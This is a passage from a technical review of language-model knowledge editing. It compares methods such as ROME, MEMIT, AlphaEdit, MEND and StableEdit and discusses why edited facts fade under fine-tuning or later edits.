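AlphaEdit takes a stricter approach to old facts. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀. They then look for its null space, which here means the directions at right angles to all of those keys. A projection matrix P removes everything else from an update. Because (ΔP)K₀ = 0, the edited layer gives the same output as before for every key in K₀:

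(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

For edits made in several rounds, the method also penalises changes to what the layer returns for the keys of earlier edits.

In the three-dimensional example, suppose the Louvre's key (0.6, 0, 0.8) is the only one to preserve. The part of the tower's key at right angles to it is (0.64, 0, −0.48). An update along this direction can still make the full change to the tower's value (ignoring a penalty on the update's size), and it leaves the Louvre's value unchanged. But the value for the key (0, 0, 1) now changes by 75% as much, in the opposite direction. If the tower's key lay entirely within the preserved directions, the projection would remove the whole update and AlphaEdit could not edit the fact.

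In practice the protection is only approximate. Real keys use almost every direction at least slightly, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ, which measures how much the keys use it, is at most 0.01. The protection is not guaranteed for keys outside the sample.

The linear theory of training would predict that further training on similar text hardly changes an edit in these directions.

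### Learning to turn gradients into edits

MEND, described in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), replaces the formula with a trained network. It starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact would use. As in Ruscio and Thompson's formula, one token's gradient is a product, δuᵀ, where u is the signal entering the layer and δ is how the loss changes with the layer's output. This matrix has rank one, so the vectors δ and u describe it completely. For a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix, they contain 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million.

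A small editor network takes u and δ as its input and returns two new vectors, ũ and δ̃. The edit, summed over the tokens if there are several, is

W̃ = W − αδ̃ũᵀ

where α is a learned step size. The editor network starts out returning its input unchanged, so at first MEND takes an ordinary gradient step.

Mitchell and colleagues train the editor network on a large set of example edits. They apply each edit it proposes and calculate a loss with two parts. The first part is high if the edited model gives the new answer a low probability when the question is rephrased, and the second is high if the model's predictions on an unrelated input have changed. They use this loss to update only the editor network. Once trained, the editor can make a new edit in a single step.

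To edit several facts at once, MEND adds up their separate edits, which interfere with each other when their keys overlap. Suppose two keys are (1,0) and (0.8,0.6), and each edit is a rank-one update along its own key. The first fact then receives its own change plus 80% of the second's. In a small question-answering model, MEND's success rate fell from 98% for a single edit to 67% for 125 simultaneous edits.

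MALMEN, the method in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning* (2023), uses the same editor network but combines its outputs differently. If the editor proposes a weight change Sⱼ for a fact with key uⱼ, then dⱼ = Sⱼuⱼ is the change in output that this fact needs. MALMEN looks for a single weight change S that comes as close as possible to all of these at once, by minimising

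Σ‖Suⱼ − dⱼ‖² + λ‖S‖²

where λ sets a penalty on large changes. With the two overlapping keys above and a very small λ, S gives each fact almost exactly its own change. MALMEN also trains the editor and runs the language model separately, which saves memory. According to Mazzia and colleagues, this lets it edit thousands of facts at once.

### Fine-tuning and outside memories

The simplest alternative is to fine-tune the model on the new sentence until it gives the new answer. The loss doesn't cover paraphrases or other facts, so training can raise the probability of "Rome" for many subjects besides the Eiffel Tower, or raise it only for the exact wording of the prompt. Constrained fine-tuning limits how far any weight may move, which reduces the effect on other subjects but can make the model even less likely to give the new answer to paraphrases.

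Other methods leave the original weights alone and store the new facts elsewhere. SERAC, for example, routes questions about rewritten facts through a separate set of weights. Later training of the original model can't overwrite facts stored this way, but it could affect whether the system finds them when needed, especially if the search relies on the model's internal activations.

An editor that stores its edits in a memory can also apply them too literally. Mitchell and colleagues tested a simple one that used a cache. It did well on question answering and fact checking but generally failed when the task was to change how a model continues a passage.

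### The usual scores and datasets

Mazzia and colleagues list criteria for a good edit, and each has a standard score. Efficacy is the share of edits that work on the original prompt, generalisation is the share that work on paraphrases, and specificity measures whether answers about other subjects stay correct or unchanged.

Some studies also measure fluency, which drops when a model repeats itself, and consistency, which is how similar the model's text about the subject is to reference texts.

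Meng and colleagues created the CounterFact dataset for their work on ROME. Each of its 21,919 records specifies a false statement to replace a true one. Each record also includes two paraphrases and ten prompts about related subjects for which the old answer is still right. For the Eiffel Tower, these subjects might include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. CounterFact uses the same lenient test as Cheng and colleagues, in which an edit succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the old one.

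The older dataset zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) consists of questions and answers, with paraphrases made by translating the questions into another language and back. Its test for success is stricter, since the intended answer must become the model's most probable one. Specificity is tested on a randomly chosen unrelated fact, which is a weaker check. GPT-2 XL got 24.2% of these unrelated facts right before editing and stayed within about one point of that after each of seven editing methods, including plain fine-tuning.

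CounterFact shows much larger differences. The table gives Meng and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL with one edit at a time, in percent.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME is the only method here that does well on all three scores. Its inventors also designed the test, but the gaps are too large to dismiss for that reason. MEND's low score on related subjects may come from its training, which penalises changes on randomly chosen inputs, few of which involve closely related subjects.

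ROME's paraphrase score still overstates what the model has learned, because the edit works in only one direction. A model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may not name it when asked for a famous tower in Rome. Guo and colleagues say that such edits do not reliably carry over to paraphrases either, and that published editors for left-to-right models raise accuracy on reversed questions by less than three percentage points. They had more success with diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words anywhere in a text and can therefore use the words on both sides. By writing each fact in both directions, they raised accuracy on reversed questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in one such model.

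MEMIT's advantage over ROME appears with large numbers of edits. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on the prompts, 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on related subjects, while ROME, applied to one fact after another, scored about 50% on each. Fine-tuning reached 99.4% on the prompts, but the model could no longer write coherent text, so the prompt score alone is not enough to judge an editing method.

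In Fang and colleagues' test, MEMIT did much worse when it added 2,000 facts to Llama 3 in successive rounds. It scored 65.7% on the prompts, compared with AlphaEdit's 98.9%. AlphaEdit also scored higher than MEMIT on related subjects, at 67.9%, but the unedited model had scored 89.5%. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee evidently did not cover many of the facts about these related subjects.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same three scores for AlphaEdit but found that the edited models wrote incoherent text. They could not tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this. Only 45% of AlphaEdit's edits succeeded on Gemma-2, possibly because Gemma-2 rescales a feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the signal, which the editing formula does not account for.

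These scores were all measured before any further training, so they don't show whether an edit survives it. Efficacy also doesn't show how much more probable the new answer is than the old one. ROME and MEND both reach at least 99% efficacy in the table, but the new answer was more probable by an average of 98 percentage points with ROME and 71 with MEND. A larger lead might let an edit weaken more before it fails, but these leads were also measured before further training.

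These methods aren't designed to make edits survive ordinary training either. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit protect old facts from the edit, and MEND's loss rewards correct answers to paraphrased prompts and unchanged answers to unrelated ones. RLEdit, a later editor network that *EMSEdit* (2025) describes, comes closest. Its training loss also includes a number of previous edits, which encourages it to preserve them when it makes the next one, but the loss doesn't cover fine-tuning on other data.

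## Why do some edited facts last longer than others?

Fine-tuning on unrelated text can erase one edited fact and leave another intact. Researchers attribute this to which layers the training changes, how the editing method stores the fact, how many edits were made, and how much data supported the old answer. More than one of these causes can affect the same edit.

Weight decay can't explain why edits fade, at least in one experiment. When Wen and Zhang fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on web text, they used a learning rate of 0.00005 and a decay of 0.01, so each step shrank the weights by one part in two million. Two passes through their 60,000 texts take about 470 steps, over which decay alone would shrink an edit by about 0.02%. But in the Windows Mobile example, the probability of "Apple" fell from 0.992 to below 0.08 in that time.

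### Which layers does training change?

If an edit changes only one layer, freezing that layer should protect it. Wen and Zhang tested this on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They edited one fact at a time, using either ROME or fine-tuning a single layer.

In one experiment, researchers edited layer 1 and then trained only the layers beyond layer 10, 20, 30 or 40. More edits survived when the trained layers started farther from layer 1. When only the layers beyond layer 40 were trained, edited facts survived as well as facts from pretraining. In a second experiment, they edited layer 10 and then trained only five consecutive layers. The fewest edits survived when those five layers were centred on layer 10, and more survived when they were farther away. Which layers were trained made little difference to facts from pretraining, probably because those facts are spread over more layers.

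Every model had to reach the same level of performance, and those with fewer trainable layers needed more passes through the data to get there, so less learning does not explain why the protected edits survived.

Cheng and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 seems to contradict this, because training only the unedited layers erased many edits. They made the edits with AlphaEdit and also tried training all of the layers or only the edited ones. The table gives their results in percent. The last column is the average accuracy on the reasoning tasks used for fine-tuning.

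| Layers trained | Edit success, 100 edits | Edit success, 1,000 edits | Task accuracy, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 100.0 | 4.8 |
| All | 98.0 | 90.6 | 81.0 |
| Only the edited layers | 66.0 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| Only the other layers | 72.0 | 60.3 | 72.5 |

On these figures, training only the unedited layers removes more edits than training every layer. Cheng and colleagues suggest this happens because each layer has to change more when fewer layers can change.

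But the figures for training all layers may be wrong. The same paper's main results include exactly the same values, 98.00% and 90.55%, for a different model, GPT-2 XL, edited with AlphaEdit and fine-tuned with DoRA. For Llama 2 with the same kind of edits, the main results show 61% and 56.9% after DoRA, and 66% and 52.4% after LoRA. All four are lower than the success rates after training only the other layers. If somebody copied the figures from the wrong model, freezing the edited layers did protect some edits, and the two papers' results show an effect in the same direction.

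The size of the effect would still differ between the two papers. Cheng and colleagues found that freezing the edited layers in Llama 2 left 72% of 100 edits working, whereas Wen and Zhang found that edits in GPT-2 XL could last as well as pretrained facts. One likely reason is that Wen and Zhang froze the next 39 layers as well as the edited one, while Cheng and colleagues trained layers on both sides of the edit. The number of edits also differed, at one in GPT-2 XL and at least 100 in Llama 2. The papers define success differently too, but this can't explain the gap, because Wen and Zhang used the stricter test. They required the new answer to be the model's top choice, ignoring filler words.

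### Key drift

An edit depends on the layers before it, which produce the key that triggers it. If training changes those layers, the same subject can produce a different key, and the edit then works less well even though the edited weights are unchanged.

In the three-dimensional example of ROME, the subject's key was (1,0,0), and the edit changed the layer's output for this key by (−1,1,0). Suppose training earlier layers changes the key to (0.8,0,0.6). The edit now changes the output by (−0.8,0.8,0), which is 80% of the intended change.

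A model can lose 20% of an edit's weight change and still give the new answer. Suppose that, in the model's final scores, the old answer was 2 points ahead of the new one before the edit and 5 points behind afterwards, a shift of 7 points. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the weight change, 80% of that shift remains, and the new answer is still 3.6 points ahead. The model would return to the old answer only if less than about 29% of the shift remained.

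Protecting other facts can make an edit more sensitive to drift. In the earlier example, ROME used the matrix C to reduce the edit's effect on the Louvre, whose key was (0.6,0,0.8). The drifted key has moved towards the Louvre's, so this version of the edit delivers only 42% of the intended change. AlphaEdit, which leaves the Louvre's output unchanged, delivers 35%. The size of the loss depends on the direction of the drift. If the key had moved to (0.8,0.6,0) instead, all three versions would deliver 80%.

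Drift can also make edits interfere with each other. Suppose a second edit, made without protection for other facts, uses the key (0,0,1). The drifted key (0.8,0,0.6) then receives 80% of its own edit's change and 60% of the second edit's. In a layer with thousands of edits, a drifting key could receive small parts of many of them.

Key drift can't be the only cause of failure. In Wen and Zhang's first experiment, the edit was in layer 1, so training only the layers after layer 10 could not change its key. Yet fewer edits survived this than survived training only the layers after layer 40. Training must therefore have changed how layers 11 to 40 used the edited layer's output.

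Neither paper measured how far the keys had moved. An experimenter could do this by running the fine-tuned model on each subject's name and comparing the resulting keys with the ones the editor used. They could also copy the edited layer's weights from before fine-tuning back into the fine-tuned model. If this restored the edit, training had damaged it in that layer; otherwise, the cause would have to lie in other layers.

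### Does AlphaEdit put facts in an unsafe place?

AlphaEdit's edits often fade more than MEMIT's. When Cheng and colleagues wrote 100 zsRE facts into Llama 2 and then fine-tuned it with LoRA, MEMIT's success rate fell from 86.0% to 76.3%, while AlphaEdit's fell from 93.3% to 58.0%.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that edits fade because of the null space. They argue that because changes there barely affect the model's existing answers, fine-tuning can put new or conflicting information there without raising the loss.

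The linear theory leads to the opposite prediction, that gradient descent leaves such directions alone. Nothing penalises a change, but nothing causes one either.

The two arguments rest on different assumptions about the fine-tuning data. The linear result applies to directions that this data never uses. Fang and colleagues instead chose directions that the keys of their Wikipedia facts hardly used in the original model. Fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks that Cheng and colleagues used could well produce keys that do use them, especially once earlier layers have changed. The gradient would then no longer be zero, and training could overwrite the edit. Cheng and colleagues would then be right that the null space is unsafe, but the reason would be that the new data uses it.

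The training method can also break the linear rule. Adam spreads its updates into weakly used directions, and LoRA can change directions that the data never uses. Suppose a layer has two inputs and LoRA adds b × (1,1) to its weights, where b starts at zero and (1,1) was set at random. Training on the input (1,0) changes b, and so changes both weights, even though the second input was always zero.

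Results from GPT-J fit this account. With 100 zsRE edits, AlphaEdit's success rate fell from 99.3% to 98.5% after full fine-tuning and to 84.7% after LoRA. If training could always overwrite the null space freely, full fine-tuning should have done more damage. In GPT-2 XL, however, full fine-tuning cut AlphaEdit's success rate from 97.2% to 18.0% and left MEMIT's at about 80%. The LoRA argument can't explain why AlphaEdit's edits were more fragile there. Key drift might, since AlphaEdit delivered the smallest share of the change in the worked example, but that example used an arbitrary direction of drift.

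AlphaEdit also loses more partly because it starts with more working edits. When Llama 2 with 1,000 edits was fine-tuned with LoRA, AlphaEdit's success rate fell from 93.2% to 50.5%, while MEMIT's fell from 51.4% to 46.5%, so AlphaEdit still ended with more working edits. Many of the facts that MEMIT failed to write may have been ones that would have been easy to erase. This doesn't explain the result for GPT-J with 10,000 edits, where AlphaEdit began slightly behind MEMIT and ended far behind, at 50.0% against 66.5%.

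### Is the old fact overwritten or suppressed?

If an edit only suppresses the old fact, the old answer could return when the edit weakens. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue that ROME and MEMIT work this way, and that different edits rely on a shared set of weights.

Holmov and colleagues tested whether each edit depends on its own set of weights. They trained a single mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited weight matrix, on thousands of edited facts. Applying the mask keeps a weight where the mask has a one and sets it to zero where the mask has a zero. The training objective favoured masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, removed few weights and kept the model's other predictions close to the original's. They then tried the mask on edits it had not been trained on. If each edit depended on its own set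 of weights, the mask should have failed on these.

It reversed most of them. All the figures in the table are percentages, and the last column shows how often the masked model's top answer matched the original model's.

| Editing method and model | Weights removed from the layer | New edits reversed | Top answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
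| ROME, Qwen-2.5 | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen-2.5 | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The mask could not have supplied the missing answers, since its training had not included these facts. But the new edits came from the same ten relations, such as a person's native language, so a general preference for likely answers could explain some of the reversals. That explanation is less convincing for the last column, where the original model's top answer came back in 60–78% of cases.

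The old facts must therefore have survived somewhere in the network, though not necessarily in the edited layer. ROME changes only one layer, so if other layers also held a fact, the edit could have overwritten one copy and left the rest.

Holmov and colleagues also traced how the edit changes the model's answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer pushed towards the new answer 35 times as strongly as it had towards the old one. Attention in later layers then added to this signal, while the later feed-forward layers changed little. The mask removed most of the extra attention. In LLaMA-3.2, the extra attention appeared mainly in layers 19 to 21, and the mask removed it there too.

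When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place during ROME edits, the success rate dropped from 98% to 38%. They conclude that the shared weights are necessary for editing. This seems right for ROME, but another method might succeed despite the mask, and they did not test AlphaEdit or trained editor networks such as MEND.

They didn't fine-tune their edited models, so their results are only indirect evidence about how long edits last. If edits depend on attention in later layers, training those layers should weaken the edits. This fits Wen and Zhang's finding that edits in layer 1 lasted longer when more of the following layers were frozen. Such dependence would also mean that a small change in the wrong place could make many edits fail together.

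The old answer should also come back as an edit fades, but the evidence for this is less favourable. Wen and Zhang tracked the answers of models with ROME edits during fine-tuning on web text, averaging the results across 50 edits. The probability of the edited answer fell quickly, and related words, such as another company or instrument, took its place. The original answer stayed unlikely, which they took as a sign that ROME had erased the old fact. Cheng and colleagues give examples of both outcomes. One edit changed the origin of the television programme *Savdhaan India* to Poland, and fine-tuning brought back "India". Another changed a man's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London".

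These results could be compatible with the edit suppressing the old fact rather than erasing it. The mask was trained to favour the old answer, whereas ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to bring it back. A half-faded edit might also leave the layer's output between the old value and the new one, such as (0.5,0.5,0) in the three-dimensional example. For Windows Mobile, a value between "Microsoft" and "Apple" might favour a third technology company. Applying the mask after fine-tuning would test whether the old fact is still present. It would be if the mask restored "Microsoft" in a model that had begun to answer "Intel".

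### Does fine-tuning drown out the edit?

Cheng and colleagues compared the internal signals of edited, fine-tuned and untouched models on 80 prompts, half about edited facts and half from the fine-tuning tasks. Fine-tuning shifted the signals much more than editing did, and in more layers. The two shifts were nearly at right angles to each other. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the larger shift overwhelms the edit.

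A larger shift from fine-tuning would not by itself make an edit fail. If an edit shifts a signal by (0,1) and fine-tuning shifts it by (3,0), the total shift is (3,1), which still contains the whole edit. For the edit to fail, later layers must respond differently to the combined signal than to the edit alone, and these measurements don't show whether they do.

The choice of prompts also matters. In a two-way comparison for GPT-J, fine-tuning clearly separated the signals on prompts from the fine-tuning tasks, but on prompts about edited facts, the signals of all versions of the model overlapped. Much of the large shift may therefore come from prompts unrelated to the edits. The comparison could have hidden small differences, because it reduced the signals to a few dimensions for plotting.

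Cheng and colleagues found that edits which survived fine-tuning had shifted the signals more beforehand than edits which failed. A stronger edit may be able to weaken more before it fails. But they used only 20 prompts for each group and did not test whether changing only an edit's strength affects how long it lasts.

A high probability for the new answer doesn't guarantee a durable edit. In Wen and Zhang's experiment, new answers had an average probability above 99% after editing with ROME, but they didn't last as well as the tracked pretrained facts, whose answers averaged about 60%. Wen and Zhang suggest that a model learns pretrained facts from many differently worded texts, while an edit usually uses a single wording and changes only a few layers.

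The word chosen as the new answer may matter too. Cheng and colleagues noticed that lasting edits often had common words as their answers, such as "English" or "piano", while fine-tuning erased rarer ones such as "Lecanorales", a group of lichens. But they based this on selected examples, and the erased answers also included words that aren't rare, such as "Poland" and "Philadelphia".

### More edits and different training data

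In GPT-J, a smaller share of edits survived fine-tuning when more edits were made. The cleanest comparison uses MEMIT on zsRE, because nearly all of those edits worked at first. After LoRA fine-tuning, the success rate fell from 99.1% to 88.8% with 100 edits, from 99.1% to 84.5% with 1,000, and from 96.6% to 66.5% with 10,000.

We would expect this if edits in the same layers interfere with one another, as in the key-drift example. Llama 2 did not follow the pattern. With 10,000 MEMIT edits, its success rate was 48.6% both before and after LoRA. Fewer than half of the edits had worked before LoRA, so those that did may have been unusually robust. Wen and Zhang also found that MEMIT's edits, made ten at a time, did not last as well as ROME's single edits. But MEMIT changed six layers and ROME only one, so the number of facts may not be the reason.

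The form of the training data also affects which edits last. Wen and Zhang fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on web text, film reviews, instructions with answers, and short factual sentences in the same format as the edits. ROME's edits were among the worst at surviving training on the first three kinds of data, but they survived training on the factual sentences better than any other method's edits. Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME ties a fact to the format of its prompt, and that training on the same format preserves this link.

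Under the linear theory, however, sentences in the same format as the edits should do more damage, because their keys should overlap more with those of the edits. The results for the other methods fit that prediction better. Edits made by fine-tuning, or by the editor network MALMEN, were damaged most by training on the factual sentences. The format explanation is therefore plausible for ROME but not a general rule. It also needs a test with edits and training data in several formats, because format was not the only difference between the factual sentences and the web text. There were only 3,000 factual sentences, and Wen and Zhang trained on them with a lower learning rate.

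Training on data full of facts may weaken edits more than training on other data. Cheng and colleagues repeated six of their experiments with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, instead of everyday reasoning questions. Edit success was lower in five of the six. The largest difference was in GPT-J with 100 MEMIT edits, where 75.6% worked after HotpotQA and 89.9% after the reasoning questions. HotpotQA covers 97,900 people, places and other entities, so it probably makes heavier use of the layers that look up facts. Some of its questions may also concern the edited subjects and directly contradict the edits.

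### Does the model spring back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer an explanation based on the amount of data behind each behaviour, though they studied alignment training rather than edited facts. They call a model "elastic" if further training on much less data than the alignment used brings it back close to its behaviour before alignment.

Ji and colleagues' theorem concerns a model trained on a large dataset, a small one and a few new examples. As new examples are added, the model's fit to both older datasets gets worse, but its fit to the small one worsens faster, by a factor roughly equal to the ratio of the two datasets' sizes. If pretraining used a million texts and alignment a thousand, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about a thousand times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches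 the weaker spring more.

The theorem treats the model as an ideal compressor of all three datasets combined, so the order of training doesn't matter. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model is trained only on the new data, and the outcome can depend on its starting weights.

If the same idea applies to edits, a fact that appeared in thousands of pretraining texts should outlast one that an editor wrote in once. Wen and Zhang's results are consistent with this: pretrained facts were stable, while edits faded. But if elasticity were the explanation, the model should also have gone back to its old answer, and in their experiment it usually gave a related word instead. A looser version, in which the model drifts towards whatever was common in its pretraining data, would fit the cases where a frequent word replaced the edited one.

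The evidence on model size is unclear. Ji and colleagues report that elasticity increases with the size of the model and the amount of pretraining data. In Cheng and colleagues' zsRE experiments, GPT-J, with six billion weights, lost about 16% of its edit success on average. The much smaller GPT-2 XL lost 41%, and the slightly larger Llama 2 lost 40%. These models also differ in design and training data, so comparing them is a poor test of the effect of size.

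Elasticity also can't explain the effect of freezing layers. The theorem depends on dataset sizes and doesn't account for where in the network a fact is stored. Yet Wen and Zhang could make the same kind of edit last or fade by changing only which layers they trained.

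## Do edits survive later edits?

Facts change, so a model may need repeated edits, which researchers call sequential or lifelong editing. Each new edit changes the same few weight matrices as the earlier ones, so it can damage an earlier edit even when the two facts are unrelated. In 2024, the leading methods ruined a model within a few hundred or a few thousand edits. Some newer methods can make hundreds of thousands of edits, though the share of old edits that still work depends heavily on the test.

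### How one edit damages another

Suppose a layer has two weights, both initially zero, and returns one number for each key. An editor wants the layer to return 1 for fact A's key, (1,0), and −1 for fact B's key, (0.6,0.8).

The first edit sets the weights to (1, 0), so A returns 1. Because the keys overlap, B now returns 0.6. The second edit has to lower B's output from 0.6 to −1, and a ROME-style update does this by moving the weights along B's key to (0.04, −1.28). A now returns only 0.04, so the second edit has removed 96% of the first edit's effect.

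If B's key had been (0,1), at right angles to A's, the second edit would not have affected A. The damage also depends on how much B's output has to change. If the editor had wanted B to return 0.6, no change would have been needed.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the general rule for ROME's formula. After n edits, the layer's output for the j-th edited fact has moved by

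Σ pᵢⱼδᵢ, summed over the later edits i = j+1, …, n

Here δᵢ is the change in output that edit i makes for its own key, and pᵢⱼ is the overlap between the two keys after ROME's correction for the directions that old facts use. In the example, the overlap is 0.6 and the change is −1.6, so A's output moves by −0.96. The oldest edit has the most terms in its sum and the newest has none, so the oldest edits should degrade most.

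Hu and colleagues measured these overlaps in six families of language models. Most were close to zero, but a few were large, and larger models had smaller overlaps. They conclude that interference builds up linearly until the model fails, which seems too pessimistic for a typical fact. The overlaps average about zero, so the effects of different edits partly cancel. If the effects were independent and equally large, 10,000 edits would move a fact's output about 100 times as far as one edit, not 10,000 times. The few large overlaps could still erase particular facts.

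The layer in the example can store both facts, since the weights (1,−2) return 1 for A and −1 for B. But these weights have a norm, or overall length, of 2.24, compared with 1 after the first edit, because storing very different values for overlapping keys takes larger weights. Repeated edits can also increase a matrix's norm just by adding up. A hundred changes, each with a norm 17% of the original matrix's, would roughly double the matrix's norm if they were at right angles to it and to each other.

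### The collapses of 2024

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited facts from the CounterFact dataset into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one at a time. With ROME, nearly every new edit worked at first, but the model gradually lost earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. After 100 to 1,000 edits, it suddenly forgot almost everything, and new edits began to fail. With MEMIT, GPT-J took about 1,400 edits before this happened, and it forgot about a third as many edits as with ROME.

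Accumulated interference could explain the slow decline, but not ROME's sudden collapse. Gupta and colleagues applied each edit that had triggered a collapse to an unedited model, and it still disabled the model. Such an edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal one. A long series of ROME edits was therefore dangerous partly because it was more likely to include one of these edits. MEMIT's collapse depended on the earlier edits, since the edit that triggered it was harmless when made first.

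Models often lost their general abilities even sooner. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested edited models on general knowledge, arithmetic and reasoning, and found that most methods preserved these abilities for only a few dozen edits. After 10,000 edits, the models answered every question with an empty string or random characters.

### Growing weights and weaker edits

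Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100. MEMIT increased the norm of the edited matrices to more than ten times its original value, and AlphaEdit doubled it. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that the norm of the edited matrices also grew in GPT-2 XL with all four methods tested, while the norms of the other layers stayed constant. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues suggest that a larger matrix produces larger outputs, which override what the other layers contribute. This helps new edits succeed but harms abilities that rely on those other layers.

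The same study found that editing methods make each new answer more probable than necessary. Unedited Llama 3 gave the right answer to a factual prompt an average probability of 49%, but edited answers reached 75–99%, depending on the method. Gupta and colleagues therefore stopped adjusting the new value as soon as the new answer became the most probable. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, this raised AlphaEdit's success rate from 72.7% to 88.4% and MEMIT's from 49.7% to 65.8%. Choosing at random between the old and new answers would score 50% on this test.

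Weaker edits thus survived later edits better as a group. Cheng and colleagues found hints that stronger edits withstand fine-tuning better, but stronger edits also do more damage to the edits already in the layer. The best strength may therefore depend on whether the model will next be fine-tuned or edited again.

### What newer methods can sustain

Three recent methods, RLEdit, UltraEdit and StableEdit, try to stop edits from pushing the model in the same direction. Each edit starts from a gradient, and the gradients of different edits may have a part in common. Making 10,000 edits would add that part to the weights 10,000 times. The methods keep a running average of the gradients and subtract it from each new one, then rescale the result by a running measure of how much the gradients vary.

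Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), who developed StableEdit, found in *More Edits, More Stable* that consecutive updates to GPT-J were then almost at right angles to each other. Edits also worked better when others had preceded them, apparently because the running averages had become more accurate. Across three models, 71–75% of StableEdit's edits worked after 500,000 edits from the WikiBigEdit dataset, compared with 66–72% of UltraEdit's.

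Ma and colleagues' results show that StableEdit's edits need normalisation to be strong enough to work, but they don't show that normalisation stops later edits from erasing earlier ones. Without normalisation, StableEdit's success rate in the model Mistral-7B fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, which they describe as a dramatic collapse. But the unedited model also scored 39.1%, and its other reported scores were almost identical to those of the model edited without normalisation, so those edits had barely changed the model.

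*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower success rates for some of the same methods after far fewer edits, and introduces its own method, LocFT-BF. The table compares the two papers' results, in percent, for zsRE facts in Llama 3. The last column is the average score on five tests, including mathematics and translation.

| Method | Edits working after 20,000 (Ma and colleagues) | Edits working after 3,000 (Yang and colleagues) | General ability after 3,000 (Yang and colleagues) |
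|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 36.8 | – | 57.3 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 26.2 | 25.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1 | 64.5 | 54.7 |
| RLEdit | 91.1 | 66.7 | 57.4 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 34.9 | 55.9 |
| StableEdit | 90.6 | – | – |
| LocFT-BF | – | 99.0 | 57.0 |

The testing method may explain much of the gap. Yang and colleagues made the model write the whole answer. The conventional test gives the model the correct preceding words at each step and checks only the next word, so a model can get credit for the end of an answer that it would never have started correctly. If Ma and colleagues used the conventional test, that alone would make their figures higher.

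Success also varies widely between models and datasets. After 20,000 edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit scored 86.1% on zsRE but 6.4% on FEVER, a dataset of factual claims. After the same number of edits to Mistral-7B, it scored zero on zsRE.

The two papers also disagree about general ability. Ma and colleagues found that Llama 3 stayed close to its original performance on five language tasks through 30,000 edits with any of the three normalised methods. Yang and colleagues report a sharp decline with RLEdit and UltraEdit beyond 20,000 edits. Ma and colleagues' tasks mostly involve sorting sentences into a few classes, which a damaged model may still manage when it can no longer solve mathematics problems.

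### Training on all the facts together

LocFT-BF is ordinary fine-tuning of a small part of the network. Earlier studies had treated fine-tuning as a poor editing method, but they usually trained the model on one fact until it learned that fact, then moved on to the next and never returned. Yang and colleagues instead trained on the whole set of facts several times, as people normally do in fine-tuning.

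The example with two weights shows why repeating earlier edits helps. After one edit for each fact, the output for A is 0.04 instead of 1. If the editor repeats both edits, A first, the output for A rises to 0.65. After a third round it reaches 0.88, and the weights are approaching (1, −2), which fits both facts exactly.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of order alone by training models on 1,000 zsRE facts in two orders, using an existing fine-tuning method called FT-M and one fact per training step. When they finished each fact before starting the next, the success rate was 75.3% in Llama 3, 41.1% in Mistral-7B and 58.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. When they cycled through all the facts instead, the rates rose to 99.7%, 100% and 99.8%.

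They also divided the facts into five groups of 200 to see which ones the model had lost. When Llama 3 learned the facts one at a time, 51% of the first group still worked at the end, compared with 71%, 76%, 86% and 96% of the later groups, in order. Hu and colleagues' formula predicts this pattern. When training cycled through all the facts, between 97% and 99% of every group still worked at the end.

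Two other fine-tuning methods stayed below 5% on zsRE in either order, one because it trained only on the last token of each answer and the other because it allowed too few weights to change. Even with FT-M, cycling lowered Llama 3's general ability from 57.3% to 39.3%. Yang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by using several facts in each training step, which averages out some of the erratic changes that single facts cause. They also searched for the best place to train, and in Llama 3 they chose the second feed-forward matrix of a single late layer because training there did little harm to other abilities.

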